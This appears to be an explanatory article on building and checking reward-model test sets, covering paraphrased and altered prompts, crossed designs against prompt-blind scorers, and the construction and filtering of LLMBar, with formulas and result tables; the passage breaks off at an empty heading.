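# Rephrased Prompts in Reward Model Evaluation: How Test Sets Are Built and Checked

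## Reward model tests and the two uses of rewriting

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Chatbot developers use these scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-N sampling uses the scores without changing the chatbot, which writes N responses to one prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In both cases, errors in the reward model can affect the responses users receive, so researchers also test reward models separately, using prompts for which they already know the better response.

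In many of these tests, a person or a program has reworded some of the prompts or changed what they ask for. How much the results can be trusted depends partly on how well the prompts were rewritten.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a test set from Meta and MIT, gives a simple example. The prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." One response is "Dolphin and shark." The other is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Both responses are true, but the first is better because the prompt asks for two animals and the second names three. A prompt with a better and a worse response is a preference pair. Researchers call the better response "chosen" and the worse one "rejected", and the preference label records which is which.

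### From scores to probabilities

Reward models learn from large collections of such pairs. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually start from a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single score. The model takes the prompt and the response together as one text.

To get from scores to preferences, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the preferences people express are a noisy reflection of those strengths. For a prompt *x* and two responses *y*₁ and *y*₂ with scores *r*, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

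$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives "Dolphin and shark" a score of 2.0 and the list of three animals 0.5. Then *e*² is about 7.39, *e*^0.5 is about 1.65, and the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or roughly 0.82. Training minimises a penalty, the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs. For this pair, the penalty is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the penalty 1.70, and training would push the scores much harder towards the right order.

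The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same 0.82, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself.

Both responses in a training pair belong to the same prompt, and the formula doesn't require the score to depend on that prompt. If the chosen responses in the training data tend to be longer, a model can lower its penalty considerably by giving longer responses higher scores. Wu and colleagues give this pattern as an example of what reward models can learn from their data. Such a model may look competent on ordinary pairs while making little use of the prompt.

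### Counting right answers

The simplest measure of a reward model is pair accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50% on average. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect pair accuracy, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

Best-of-N accuracy is stricter. The model sees N responses, only one of them right, and succeeds only if it gives that response the top score, so guessing succeeds 1/N of the time. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) use one right response and three wrong ones for most of *RewardBench 2*, so the chance level there is 25%. They argue that a lower chance level leaves more room for models to improve and makes it easier to tell a weak score from a lucky one on the hardest questions.

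Scores on the two measures are not directly comparable. Suppose a model ranks the right response above any single wrong one 90% of the time. To get a best-of-4 prompt correct, it must rank the right response above all three wrong ones. Its best-of-4 accuracy is still 90% if its mistakes always fall on the same prompts, but drops to 70% if no two fall on the same prompt. A lower score on a best-of-4 test therefore does not necessarily mean that the questions were harder.

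### RewardBench, the common starting set

Most later work builds on RewardBench or uses it for comparison. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) released it from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, and Lambert's textbook describes it as the first benchmark for reward models. Before then, developers mostly tested their models on held-out parts of older preference data, where accuracy had a ceiling of 60 to 70% because people had so often disagreed about the pairs of responses. RewardBench was meant to contain pairs whose labels had a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact.

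The core set has 2,985 trios, each made of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

| Section | Trios | Main sources | What separates chosen from rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval and MT Bench, two tests of chatbots | A stronger model's response against a weaker one's, or a high rating against a low one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | MT Bench and LLMBar, a test of instruction following | Closer ratings, or a response that follows the instruction against one that strays from it |
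| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer and Ai2's own refusal data | A refusal against harmful text, or a helpful response against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack for code, PRM800K for mathematics | Working code against buggy code, or a reference solution against a wrong one |

Almost all of these prompts come from older datasets. The main exception is 200 refusal trios, which came from a collection still in development at Ai2. The builders mainly contributed the pairing and checking. They reviewed the pairs by hand and threw out about a tenth of the responses in the MT Bench part. In their guidelines, they instructed checkers not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard, since skipping hard pairs would have made the set artificially easy.

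A model's section score is its pair accuracy over the trios in that section. The exception is Reasoning, where the mathematics trios get extra weight so that code and mathematics count equally. The original leaderboard also averaged in a fifth section, made of older preference test sets, at half weight.

### Paraphrases and altered prompts

A paraphrase is a rewrite meant to keep the meaning. Wu and colleagues had a language model reword the ocean prompt as "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea." "Dolphin and shark" is still the better response, so the original preference label still applies and nobody has to judge the pair again. If a reward model ranked the two responses correctly for the original prompt but reverses the order for the paraphrase, its scores depend on wording that should not matter.

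Test builders can paraphrase the prompt, the responses, or both. Wu and colleagues reworded the prompt and both responses. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how reward models handle different stylistic preferences, paraphrases only the prompts. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a test set in which only the responses are paraphrased.

The scores don't need to stay exactly the same. Wu and colleagues point out that putting a response in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably worsens its style, which would justify a lower score. If both responses are put in quotation marks, though, their order should stay the same, so these tests look mainly at the order. One measure is ranking consistency, the share of cases in which the order of the responses is the same under every paraphrase of the prompt. Ranking consistency doesn't measure accuracy, since a model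 that always ranks the wrong response first is perfectly consistent.

An altered prompt resembles the original but asks for something else. Changing one word of the ocean prompt gives "Name two animal species that live in the desert," and a good response to that is "Camel and scorpion." The same response is wrong for the ocean prompt, but the error can't be detected from the response alone, because it still names two animals, briefly and in the form requested. The new preference pair consists of the ocean prompt, "Dolphin and shark" as the chosen response, and "Camel and scorpion" as the rejected one. A reward model can rank this pair reliably only if its score depends on what the prompt asks.

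RewardBench has contained pairs of this kind from the start. In 226 of the 456 Chat Hard trios, the rejected response answers a similar instruction rather than the prompt itself. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built these trios for LLMBar, which they describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They retrieved the similar instruction from the same dataset as the prompt in 134 cases and had GPT-4 write it in the other 92.

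Wu and colleagues use "robustness" for the property that paraphrases test. They discuss it alongside "sensitivity", the response to changes of meaning, which *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had examined. A good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other. For example, a scorer that sees only the response gives the same scores however the prompt is reworded, so its rankings are perfectly consistent under paraphrase. But if a test uses the ocean prompt and the desert prompt with the same two responses, the right order reverses between the prompts while the scorer's order stays the same, so it gets exactly one of the two right.

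A paraphrase fails if it changes the meaning of the prompt. If the language model had written "Identify some species that inhabit the sea", it would have dropped the word "two", which is the only reason to reject the longer response. An altered prompt can fail because its meaning is too close to the original. "Name two large animal species that live in the ocean" might yield "Blue whale and whale shark", which also answers the original prompt, so the response labelled wrong is right. Zeng and colleagues warn of this problem and removed or repaired such pairs by hand. In either case, the preference label is wrong or has no basis, and the test penalises a reward model for a reasonable ranking.

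### Why builders rewrite, and who does the work

One reason to rewrite existing prompts is to save work. A new preference pair needs a prompt, two responses and a judgement, and the judgement takes the most work if people make it carefully. A paraphrased prompt keeps the label of the original. In *RMGAP*, language models wrote two paraphrases of each prompt, which turned the four prompts in every test item into twelve without a new judgement. Because the twelve prompts are rewordings of the same four requests, they improve the measure of stability but add hardly any coverage.

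Fresh prompts are also scarce. Malik and colleagues compared their test with eight earlier ones and found that only one of the eight used unseen prompts. Most of the others took theirs from well-known chatbot tests. When a reward model test and a chatbot test share prompts, their results may agree for that reason alone, which makes it hard to assess the common claim that a high-scoring reward model will produce a better chatbot. Malik and colleagues obtained unreleased prompts from real users, which few test builders can do, and even they had a language model alter some of these prompts to get wrong responses. For everyone else, rewriting is an easy way to get new text from old prompts, though a paraphrase is only partly new because the underlying question stays the same.

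The reason that seems to me strongest on the merits is control, and it applies most to altered prompts.

Responses from two different models differ in length, tone, layout and correctness, and people often disagree about which is better. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 66% and 63% between human annotators on two widely used sets, where chance is 50%. If the same model answers the ocean prompt and the desert prompt, the two responses will look much alike and differ mainly in which question they answer, so anyone can check the label by seeing which response answers the given prompt.

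People, language models or fixed templates can do the rewriting. People work slowly but can target their changes precisely, and Zeng and colleagues wrote 46 of LLMBar's pairs by hand. Templates are simple rules that a program applies, such as the one Wu and colleagues used to put spaces around every punctuation mark. They preserve the meaning by design but often produce text unlike anything a user would type.

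Language models can produce natural text in any quantity, but they sometimes make mistakes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* used GPT-4.1 to rewrite responses, with instructions to keep the meaning of each one while sharing as few words with it as possible. The researchers read 40 of the rewrites and judged 39 valid. The exception came from a prompt with a single correct answer, such as the name of a particular country. Changing the wording of such an answer changes the answer itself, so instructions to vary the words as much as possible are riskiest when the answer is short and exact.

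A shortcut is a feature that predicts the preference label but does not affect which response is better. It may already be in the original data. In RewardBench's mathematics trios, for example, Wu and colleagues found correct answers in one format and incorrect answers in another. Rewriting can also introduce a shortcut, for instance if a language model rewords only the rejected responses.

A leak occurs when a model's training data includes test material or a close rewrite of it. The model may then score well from memory. Lambert and colleagues acknowledged this risk for RewardBench because its chat prompts came from public chatbot tests, which some developers may have trained on.

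## Contrast sets and Contrast Instructions: similar prompts with different right answers

Testing reward models with altered prompts comes from an older practice in language research. Researchers had people edit test inputs slightly so that the right label changed, then checked whether a model's answer changed too.

### Edits made by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In one task, the editors had to revise film reviews labelled positive or negative so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. One editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Kaushik and colleagues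 paid $0.65 per revision, inspected every revised review themselves and rejected about 2%.

A simple linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on other originals but 51.0% on revised ones, where guessing gives 50%. It relied on words such as "romantic" and "horror", which indicate a film's genre more than the reviewer's opinion. The editors had no reason to change those words, so in the revised reviews the words pointed to the wrong label. BERT, a pretrained language model, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT dropped from 72.2% to 39.7% when editors rewrote the first sentence.

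A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one test item. In a task about pairs of photographs, for example, changing "twice the number of dogs" to "three times the number of dogs" makes a true sentence false. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, preferred expert editors because, they argued, crowd workers can't easily learn what a dataset should test. Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, did the editing. Most edits took one to three minutes. The editors worked without seeing model outputs, to avoid drifting towards one model's weaknesses.

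Across ten datasets, strong models of the time scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues also counted how often a model got an original and all its edited versions right. On the photograph task, the model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and it got every version right in only 30.1% of the sets. The edited items were not much harder for people. On four of the datasets, researchers who had not made the edits scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals.

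Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could do this, because reliably changing the right answer usually requires a model that can already do the task.

### Finding similar prompts instead of writing them

Shen and colleagues avoided that problem by searching existing datasets. Large datasets often contain similar prompts with different good responses, so nobody has to write new ones. Their test, Contrast Instructions, draws on four datasets: questions from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), sentences to translate, articles to summarise and tweets to paraphrase.

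To find the pairs, they used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a vector. The cosine between two vectors is a rough measure of how close the texts are in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. They kept pairs of prompts with a cosine between 0.75 and 0.9, using the lower limit to keep the prompts similar and the upper limit to exclude paraphrases. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, and the second asks for those in additive models. The right responses are cyan, magenta and yellow for the first, and red, green and blue for the second.

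Each item therefore has two prompts, *x*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ, and the response that people preferred for each, *y*ᴬ and *y*ᴮ. Shen and colleagues define two measures, each a share of items:

$$\text{Response consistency: } r(x^A, y^A) > r(x^A, y^B)$$

$$\text{Instruction consistency: } r(x^A, y^A) > r(x^B, y^A)$$

Response consistency is ordinary pair accuracy, with the other prompt's response as the rejected one. Instruction consistency keeps the response fixed and compares its scores under the two prompts.

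The Contrast Instructions paper tested a separate reward model for each dataset, each built from LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For the human score, three of the paper's authors voted on 100 randomly chosen items.

| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Standard reward models | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
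| With synonym training and score averaging | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
| With contrast pairs in training | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% | not reported |

The standard models performed competently on ordinary pairs but close to chance on these, probably because ordinary training pairs rarely include a good answer to a different question. Reward models therefore get little training in scoring such answers low.

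The other rows fit this explanation. Shen and colleagues first tried two simple remedies: replacing words in the training responses with synonyms, and averaging a response's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Neither supplies mismatched responses, and both gave small gains. Adding pairs in the contrast format to the training data helped more, although Shen and colleagues call that comparison unfair because the training then resembles the test. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose by only one point, so an ordinary test would hardly have shown the improvement.

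### What instruction consistency measures

The low instruction consistency is harder to interpret. Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, it doesn't settle whether the scores for one prompt are generally higher than those for another, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| | "Dolphin and shark" | "Camel and scorpion" |
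|---|---|---|
| Two animals that live in the ocean | 2 | 0 |
| Two animals that live in the desert | 3 | 5 |

The model ranks the responses correctly for both prompts, but it fails on instruction consistency because it scores "Dolphin and shark" higher under the desert prompt than under the ocean prompt. This failure doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which never compares scores across prompts. It can matter when developers filter training data from many prompts by score, the use Modrzejewski and Radzikowski study. For most other purposes, response consistency is more useful.

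Newer reward models usually score a response lower when it is paired with an unrelated prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response under its own prompt and under four random others. For the seven models in their main comparison, the response's own prompt produced the highest score for 88% to 99% of responses, compared with 20% by chance. Similar prompts are a harder test. When a language model wrote related prompts that asked for something else, the average drop in score from the original prompt was smaller than with random prompts for all seven models.

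They also ran a control that replaced the response with a stock reply thanking the user and promising to help. This reply suits every prompt equally well, so the original prompt should score higher than all three related prompts 25% of the time. For two of the models, it did so 43% and 47% of the time. Those models' scores depended on the prompt itself, regardless of the response, which is a risk in any test that compares scores across rewritten prompts.

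### The effect on chatbots

Shen and colleagues also tested whether a more consistent reward model produces a better chatbot. They used reinforcement learning to train two chatbots on Stack Exchange data, one with the standard reward model and one with a more consistent model. Human raters compared the chatbots' answers to 500 questions. They preferred the chatbot trained with the more consistent model in 42.2% of comparisons and the standard one in 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. They also rated its answers as more useful (57.8% against 50.9%), but relevance and factual accuracy hardly differed. On MT Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, it scored 3.89 on single questions, compared with 3.44 for the standard chatbot.

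This evidence is encouraging but thin, since it comes from a single pair of chatbots on one dataset. Shen and colleagues also describe the more consistent reward model as trained with contrast pairs in the main text, but as having synonym training in an appendix. If the main text is right, the model also had additional training data, which could explain part of the improvement.

### Why crossing defeats a prompt-blind scorer

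A set of *n* prompts *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and *n* responses *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ is crossed if each *y*ᵢ is right for *x*ᵢ and wrong for the other prompts. A prompt-blind scorer takes only the response as input, so it gives each response *y* the same score *s*(*y*) for every prompt.

Now pick any two responses, *y*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ. Under *x*ᵢ, the scorer is right if *s*(*y*ᵢ) > *s*(*y*ⱼ). Under *x*ⱼ, the preference label reverses and the scorer is right if *s*(*y*ⱼ) > *s*(*y*ᵢ). Without ties, exactly one of these holds. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways to pick two responses, and each gives one right ranking and one wrong one:

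$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{n(n-1)/2}{n(n-1)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

For best-of-N, the same response gets the top score under every prompt. It is right for only one prompt, so the scorer succeeds 1/*n* of the time.

The ocean and desert prompts are the case *n* = 2. The scorer gets one prompt right and the other wrong, whichever response it prefers. Gardner and colleagues' stricter measure counts a pair of prompts as correct only when the model gets both right. The scorer gets 0% on that measure, while random guessing would get 25%.

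A scorer that ignores the prompt gets exactly 50%, whether it relies on length, tone or traces of the rewriter's style. Random guessing gets 50% only on average. Adding a constant for each prompt doesn't change the scorer's result, because the constant cancels when it compares two responses to the same prompt. To do better, a scorer has to use the match between prompt and response, though its method may be shallow, such as counting shared words.

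Later datasets use the same idea. For *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 items in which an added context reverses the preference between two responses to the same prompt. *RMGAP* uses four prompts and four responses, and each prompt favours a different response.

In a one-sided set, each response is either always chosen or always rejected. In LLMBar's altered-instruction pairs, for example, the response to the similar instruction is always rejected. If every chosen response in such a set is longer than the rejected response it is paired with, a scorer that measures only length gets 100%. Crossing the set would remove this shortcut, but each response must then be wrong for the other prompt. If the altered prompt had been "Name two animal species", "Camel and scorpion" would still be wrong for the ocean prompt, but "Dolphin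 and shark" would be right for both prompts, so the pair would work in only one direction.

Contrast Instructions could be used as a crossed set, but its formula for response consistency uses only *x*ᴬ. If the order of the two prompts is arbitrary, a scorer that ignores the prompt should get about 50%, but only testing both prompts would guarantee that. The same scorer gets 0% on instruction consistency, because its two scores are always equal and a tie doesn't count as correct. The standard models got 49.4% on this measure, so their scores did change with the prompt, but they did not tend to be higher for the right one.

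### Running a prompt-blind scorer as a test

For a set that isn't fully crossed, builders can train a prompt-blind scorer and see how well it does. If it does well, the set contains shortcuts, but a poor result rules out only the shortcuts that this scorer could learn.

Kaushik and colleagues ran an early version on their second task. Each item has a premise and a hypothesis, and the label records whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier given only the hypotheses was right on 69.0% of the original items, about twice what always choosing the most common label would give. Editors then rewrote each premise twice, once for each of the other two labels, and left the hypothesis unchanged. The classifier was right on 15.4% of the rewritten items.

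That is almost exactly what we would expect from crossing. Where the classifier was right on the original, it had to be wrong on both new versions. In the other 31% of cases, it was right on one of the two, so its accuracy on the new versions should be 15.5%. With the originals included, each hypothesis appears once with each label, so the classifier can be right only a third of the time.

When editors rewrote the hypotheses instead, the same classifier scored 53.2%, so the new hypotheses still contained cues to their labels. It scored 34.3% on both kinds of edit together, close to chance, because a score far below chance and one well above it averaged out. Builders who pool different kinds of rewrite can therefore miss a shortcut.

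A rougher test is to run an existing reward model without the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that, in mathematics, removing the question only slightly reduced best-of-N performance. Substituting a different question lowered performance the most, so the models did react to the question when they had one. But they could rank most of the solutions without it, perhaps because a faulty step is often visible in the solution itself. When removing the question makes so little difference to a test's results, a good score on that test is weak evidence that a reward model checks whether the solution answers the question.

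### Shared answers and loose matches

Automatic search uses only the cosine similarity of the prompts, so it can pair prompts whose answers are interchangeable. In one pair from Contrast Instructions, both tweets are about the American footballer EJ Manuel being the first quarterback picked in the draft. The response to one is "My boy EJ Manuel being the 1st QB picked", and the response to the other is "EJ Manuel selected as the 1st QB in the 2013 NFL Draft". Either response would be a passable paraphrase of either tweet, so the preference label has little basis.

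Such items also limit what a perfect reward model could score. If two responses suit both prompts equally well, even a careful judge can only guess and will be wrong half the time. The human annotators missed 17.2% of the items on response consistency. If all of these misses came from such guesses, about a third of the items would have responses that suit both prompts equally well. The true share may be lower because some misses were probably ordinary mistakes, but Shen and colleagues don't separate the two causes.

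Other pairs have prompts that differ too much. One summarisation item pairs a story about a woman who lost her home in a storm with one about a couple's fertility treatment. A reward model could get this item right from the topic alone, without following any fine distinction in the prompt. The standard model still scored 47.7% on the summaries, its worst result on the four datasets.

Found pairs also make errors harder to explain, because the prompts can differ in subject, length and difficulty at once. With deliberate edits, researchers know what changed, so Gardner and colleagues could report that a model scored 67.5 on a reading test when editors had added a reasoning step but 47.3 when they had changed the order of events. The Contrast Instructions results can't be broken down this way, since nobody chose how the prompts in a pair should differ.

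## LLMBar: wrong answers made from altered instructions

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar in 2023 to test judge models, which are language models that read a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. LLMBar can also test a reward model by having it score both responses. The test set uses both found and written prompts.

LLMBar has 419 preference pairs, each with one response that follows the prompt and one that doesn't. Zeng and colleagues tried to keep only pairs where this is a matter of fact rather than taste. The 100 "natural" pairs come from two older collections, AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², and Zeng and colleagues repaired or discarded pairs without a clear answer. One discarded prompt asked for any yes-or-no question. One response asked about having lunch and the other about attending a meeting, and AlpacaFarm had labelled the lunch question as better.

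The other 319 pairs are "adversarial", which here means that the wrong response tends to look better than the right one. The wrong responses come from four sources:

| Subset | Pairs | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | A good answer to a similar prompt from the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar prompt that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's deliberately unhelpful answer to the original prompt |
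| Manual | 46 | Chosen or written by the researchers |

The original prompts came from Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT, three public collections of prompts and responses. Some of the Alpaca prompts later leaked into training data for reward models.

### Finding a neighbour

For the Neighbor subset, Zeng and colleagues searched each dataset *D* by cosine similarity, as in Contrast Instructions, but with vectors from a model called INSTRUCTOR. The altered prompt *x*′ for an original prompt *x* is

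$$x' = \underset{x'' \in D,\ \mathrm{sim}(x, x'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(x, x'')$$

The search excludes every prompt whose similarity to *x* is ε or higher and picks the most similar of the rest. For example, if ε is 0.8 and the three nearest prompts have similarities of 0.93, 0.78 and 0.41, the search skips the first as a likely paraphrase and picks the second.

The threshold works like the upper limit in Contrast Instructions, but this formula has no lower limit, so a prompt with no similar prompts in its dataset can be paired with a very different one. LLMBar's filter, described below, reduces this problem by removing pairs in which the mismatch is easy to spot.

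A version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions answered the original prompt in each pair. For the altered prompt, Zeng and colleagues used the response already in the dataset, which came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in Alpaca, a person in OpenAssistant, and ChatGPT in ShareGPT. The wrong answers therefore came from stronger writers than the relatively weak model that answered the original prompts.

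The weaker model writes the correct response in order to mislead judges that go by appearance. If one model had written both responses, a judge that ignored the prompt would have had little reason to prefer either and would have scored about 50%, the same as guessing. With this arrangement, a judge that prefers polish picks the wrong response and scores well below 50%. The drawback is that the two responses differ in polish as well as in which question they answer.

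### One pair from start to finish

The original prompt in one Neighbor pair asks for the surface area of a cube with a side length of 4. The search returned a prompt asking how to calculate the surface area of a cube. The two prompts are very similar, but the first calls for a number and the second for a method.

LLaMA-7B answered "144", but the right answer is 96, because a cube with sides of 4 has six faces, each with an area of 16. Alpaca's response to the other prompt explains the method in two sentences and ends with the formula 6*s*². The pair passed the filter despite the error, and Zeng and colleagues changed 144 to 96 when they checked it by hand. In the finished pair, "96" is the chosen response and Alpaca's explanation is the rejected one.

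When the filter ran, the response labelled as right was wrong, while the explanation at least contained a correct formula, so a judge had good reason to prefer it. Any filter that keeps pairs where judges disagree with the label will also keep pairs whose label is wrong, so filtering can raise the share of bad labels. Checking by hand is therefore especially important after filtering.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use this pattern to find labeling errors. They suspect a label when stronger models disagree with it more often than weaker ones do. They audited seven test sets, including RewardBench, which contains LLMBar. The most common problem they found was a label that was based on how the item was constructed and didn't identify the better response.

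The cube pair also has a smaller flaw. The rejected explanation describes multiplying the side by itself twice, which, taken literally, gives the volume. A careful judge could reject it for that reason without noticing that it answers a different question.

### GPT-4, ChatGPT and people as rewriters

For GPTInst, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt and asked it to write a different but closely related one. A correct response to the new prompt had to look as much as possible like a correct response to the original, while being wrong for the original prompt. ChatGPT then answered the new prompt, and its answer became the rejected response.

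GPT-4 could alter instructions, but it tended to do so in the same way, by swapping a phrase for a related one. It changed a question about the meaning of "smaller fish to fry" to one about "bigger fish to fry", and a request for advice on starting a conversation with a stranger to one about ending a conversation politely. Zeng and colleagues judged the results less varied than the retrieved prompts. This limits what the subset can test, since a judge could do well by checking whether the prompt's key phrase appears in the response.

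They also tried ChatGPT as the rewriter, but it failed in almost every case. The third condition is probably the hard one, because the rewriter has to work out what a correct answer to each prompt would be.

GPT-4 sometimes changed the prompt too little. In one published example, the original prompt asks why people feel remorse when they see their actions as immoral, and GPT-4's version asks why they feel guilt when they believe their behaviour is unethical. The new version is close to a paraphrase, so a good answer to either question would also answer the other. If a pair built on it reached the final set, its label would have almost no basis.

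Retrieved prompts don't follow this pattern of swapped phrases. The cube prompts differ in the kind of answer they need, a difference GPT-4 might not have produced. But retrieval limits researchers to the prompts in the dataset, so they can't decide in advance what kind of difference to test. When Malik and colleagues later used the approach on a larger scale in RewardBench 2, they had a language model alter the prompts.

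For GPTOut, Zeng and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and asked GPT-4 to answer it in a way that looked correct but gave no real help. Most attempts were either correct or obviously bad. For example, when asked why 4/16 equals 1/4, GPT-4 wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. Only 47 pairs remained after such attempts were removed.

Some of these labels are also harder to defend, because there is no second question to explain why the rejected response is wrong. In one example, a user asks for a nickname. The chosen response asks for an interesting fact about the user, and the rejected response offers "Nickname". Zeng and colleagues reasonably argue that nobody would accept "Nickname" as a genuine nickname, but the chosen response doesn't offer one at all.

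The handwritten pairs are clearer. One prompt asks what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The chosen response says in one sentence that there was an independence referendum. The rejected response is a long paragraph about the region's culture, economy and politics that never mentions the vote. Writing pairs by hand let the researchers target a particular weakness, but they produced only 46 pairs.

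### The ChatGPT filter

Zeng and colleagues filtered the candidate pairs to keep the difficult ones. Four ChatGPT-based judges from AlpacaFarm each compared the two responses in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair. If most verdicts matched the intended label, the researchers dropped the pair. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand.

A pair therefore stayed only if at least four of the eight verdicts were wrong. Overall, at most half of the verdicts on the remaining pairs can be right, however accurate the judges were on the full pool of candidates.

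In an extreme case, a judge is consistently right on 70 of 100 candidates and consistently wrong on the other 30. The filter drops the 70, so the same judge's accuracy falls from 70% to zero. A second judge whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's would score about the same on the 30 as on all 100. Real judges fall between these extremes, since many of them favor the same features in a response.

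These are the results with a plain prompt that only asked which response was better, along with two reward models from AlpacaFarm:

| | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 64.2% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 51.1% | 66.8% | 62.8% | 62.0% | 60.7% |
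| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.0% | 19.0% | 25.5% | 55.3% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 17.9% | 29.3% | 43.6% | 37.0% | 32.0% |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 70.0% | 38.1% | 30.4% | 51.1% | 32.6% | 38.0% |
| Reward model trained on language models' labels | 68.0% | 17.9% | 20.7% | 59.6% | 26.1% | 31.1% |

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter partly explains ChatGPT's 32.0%, so the figure does not measure the share of such questions that ChatGPT could answer in general.

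LLaMA-2 wasn't used in the filtering and scored almost the same, which suggests that the filter doesn't fully explain the low scores. But a filter based on ChatGPT would also lower LLaMA-2's score if the two models tend to fail on the same pairs.

A side experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. Zeng and colleagues started with a prompt, a LLaMA-7B response and a better-written response from the dataset. They found a rule about wording that only the LLaMA-7B response happened to satisfy, then added it to the prompt and made clear that it mattered more than quality. This made the weaker response the correct one without changing either response.

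They selected these pairs by hand and mention no ChatGPT filter for them. Even so, ChatGPT was right on only 28.1% of them, LLaMA-2 on 21.3%, PaLM 2 on 19.1% and GPT-4 on 46.6%. Language models have trouble checking rules about exact wording, and a judge that can't check the rule will probably fall back on general quality. A gap in quality can evidently push scores far below chance without any filtering. It is still unclear how much further the filter lowers scores, but the judges' scores on the unfiltered candidates would show this.

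### What scores below 50% mean

ChatGPT's score of 17.9% on Neighbor is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so its verdicts depend on something that predicts the label very well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing every verdict would raise the score to 82.1%, well above GPT-4's 64.2%, with no better understanding of the prompts.

A weakness of the design is that in every Neighbor pair, the chosen response originally came from LLaMA-7B and the rejected one came from a stronger writer. A reward model that prefers plain, short or slightly clumsy text could therefore do well on these pairs even if it gives the prompt little weight. Low scores on LLMBar are good evidence that a model gives the prompt too little weight, but high scores are weaker evidence that it gives the prompt enough.

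Testing each pair of responses under both prompts would remove the problem, because the polished response is correct under the altered prompt. In the cube pair, each response would be correct only under its own prompt, since "96" doesn't answer a question about how to calculate something.

Scores near 50% also need careful interpretation. Falcon-180B scored much higher than ChatGPT on the adversarial pairs, at 47.6%, but it was a worse judge. Zeng and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that always picks the response shown first gets exactly 50%. When Falcon had to explain its reasoning before answering, it picked the same response in both orders for only 12% of pairs, which means it was mostly choosing by position.

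The differences between the subsets are harder to interpret. Every model in the table except the reward model trained on human labels scored lowest on Neighbor. This may be because retrieved prompts make harder tests than GPT-4's phrase swaps, or because the chosen responses came from different sources. In Neighbor they always came from LLaMA-7B, whereas in GPTInst some came from the dataset and could be as polished as the rejected ones. These data can't separate the two explanations.

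### Agreement between people

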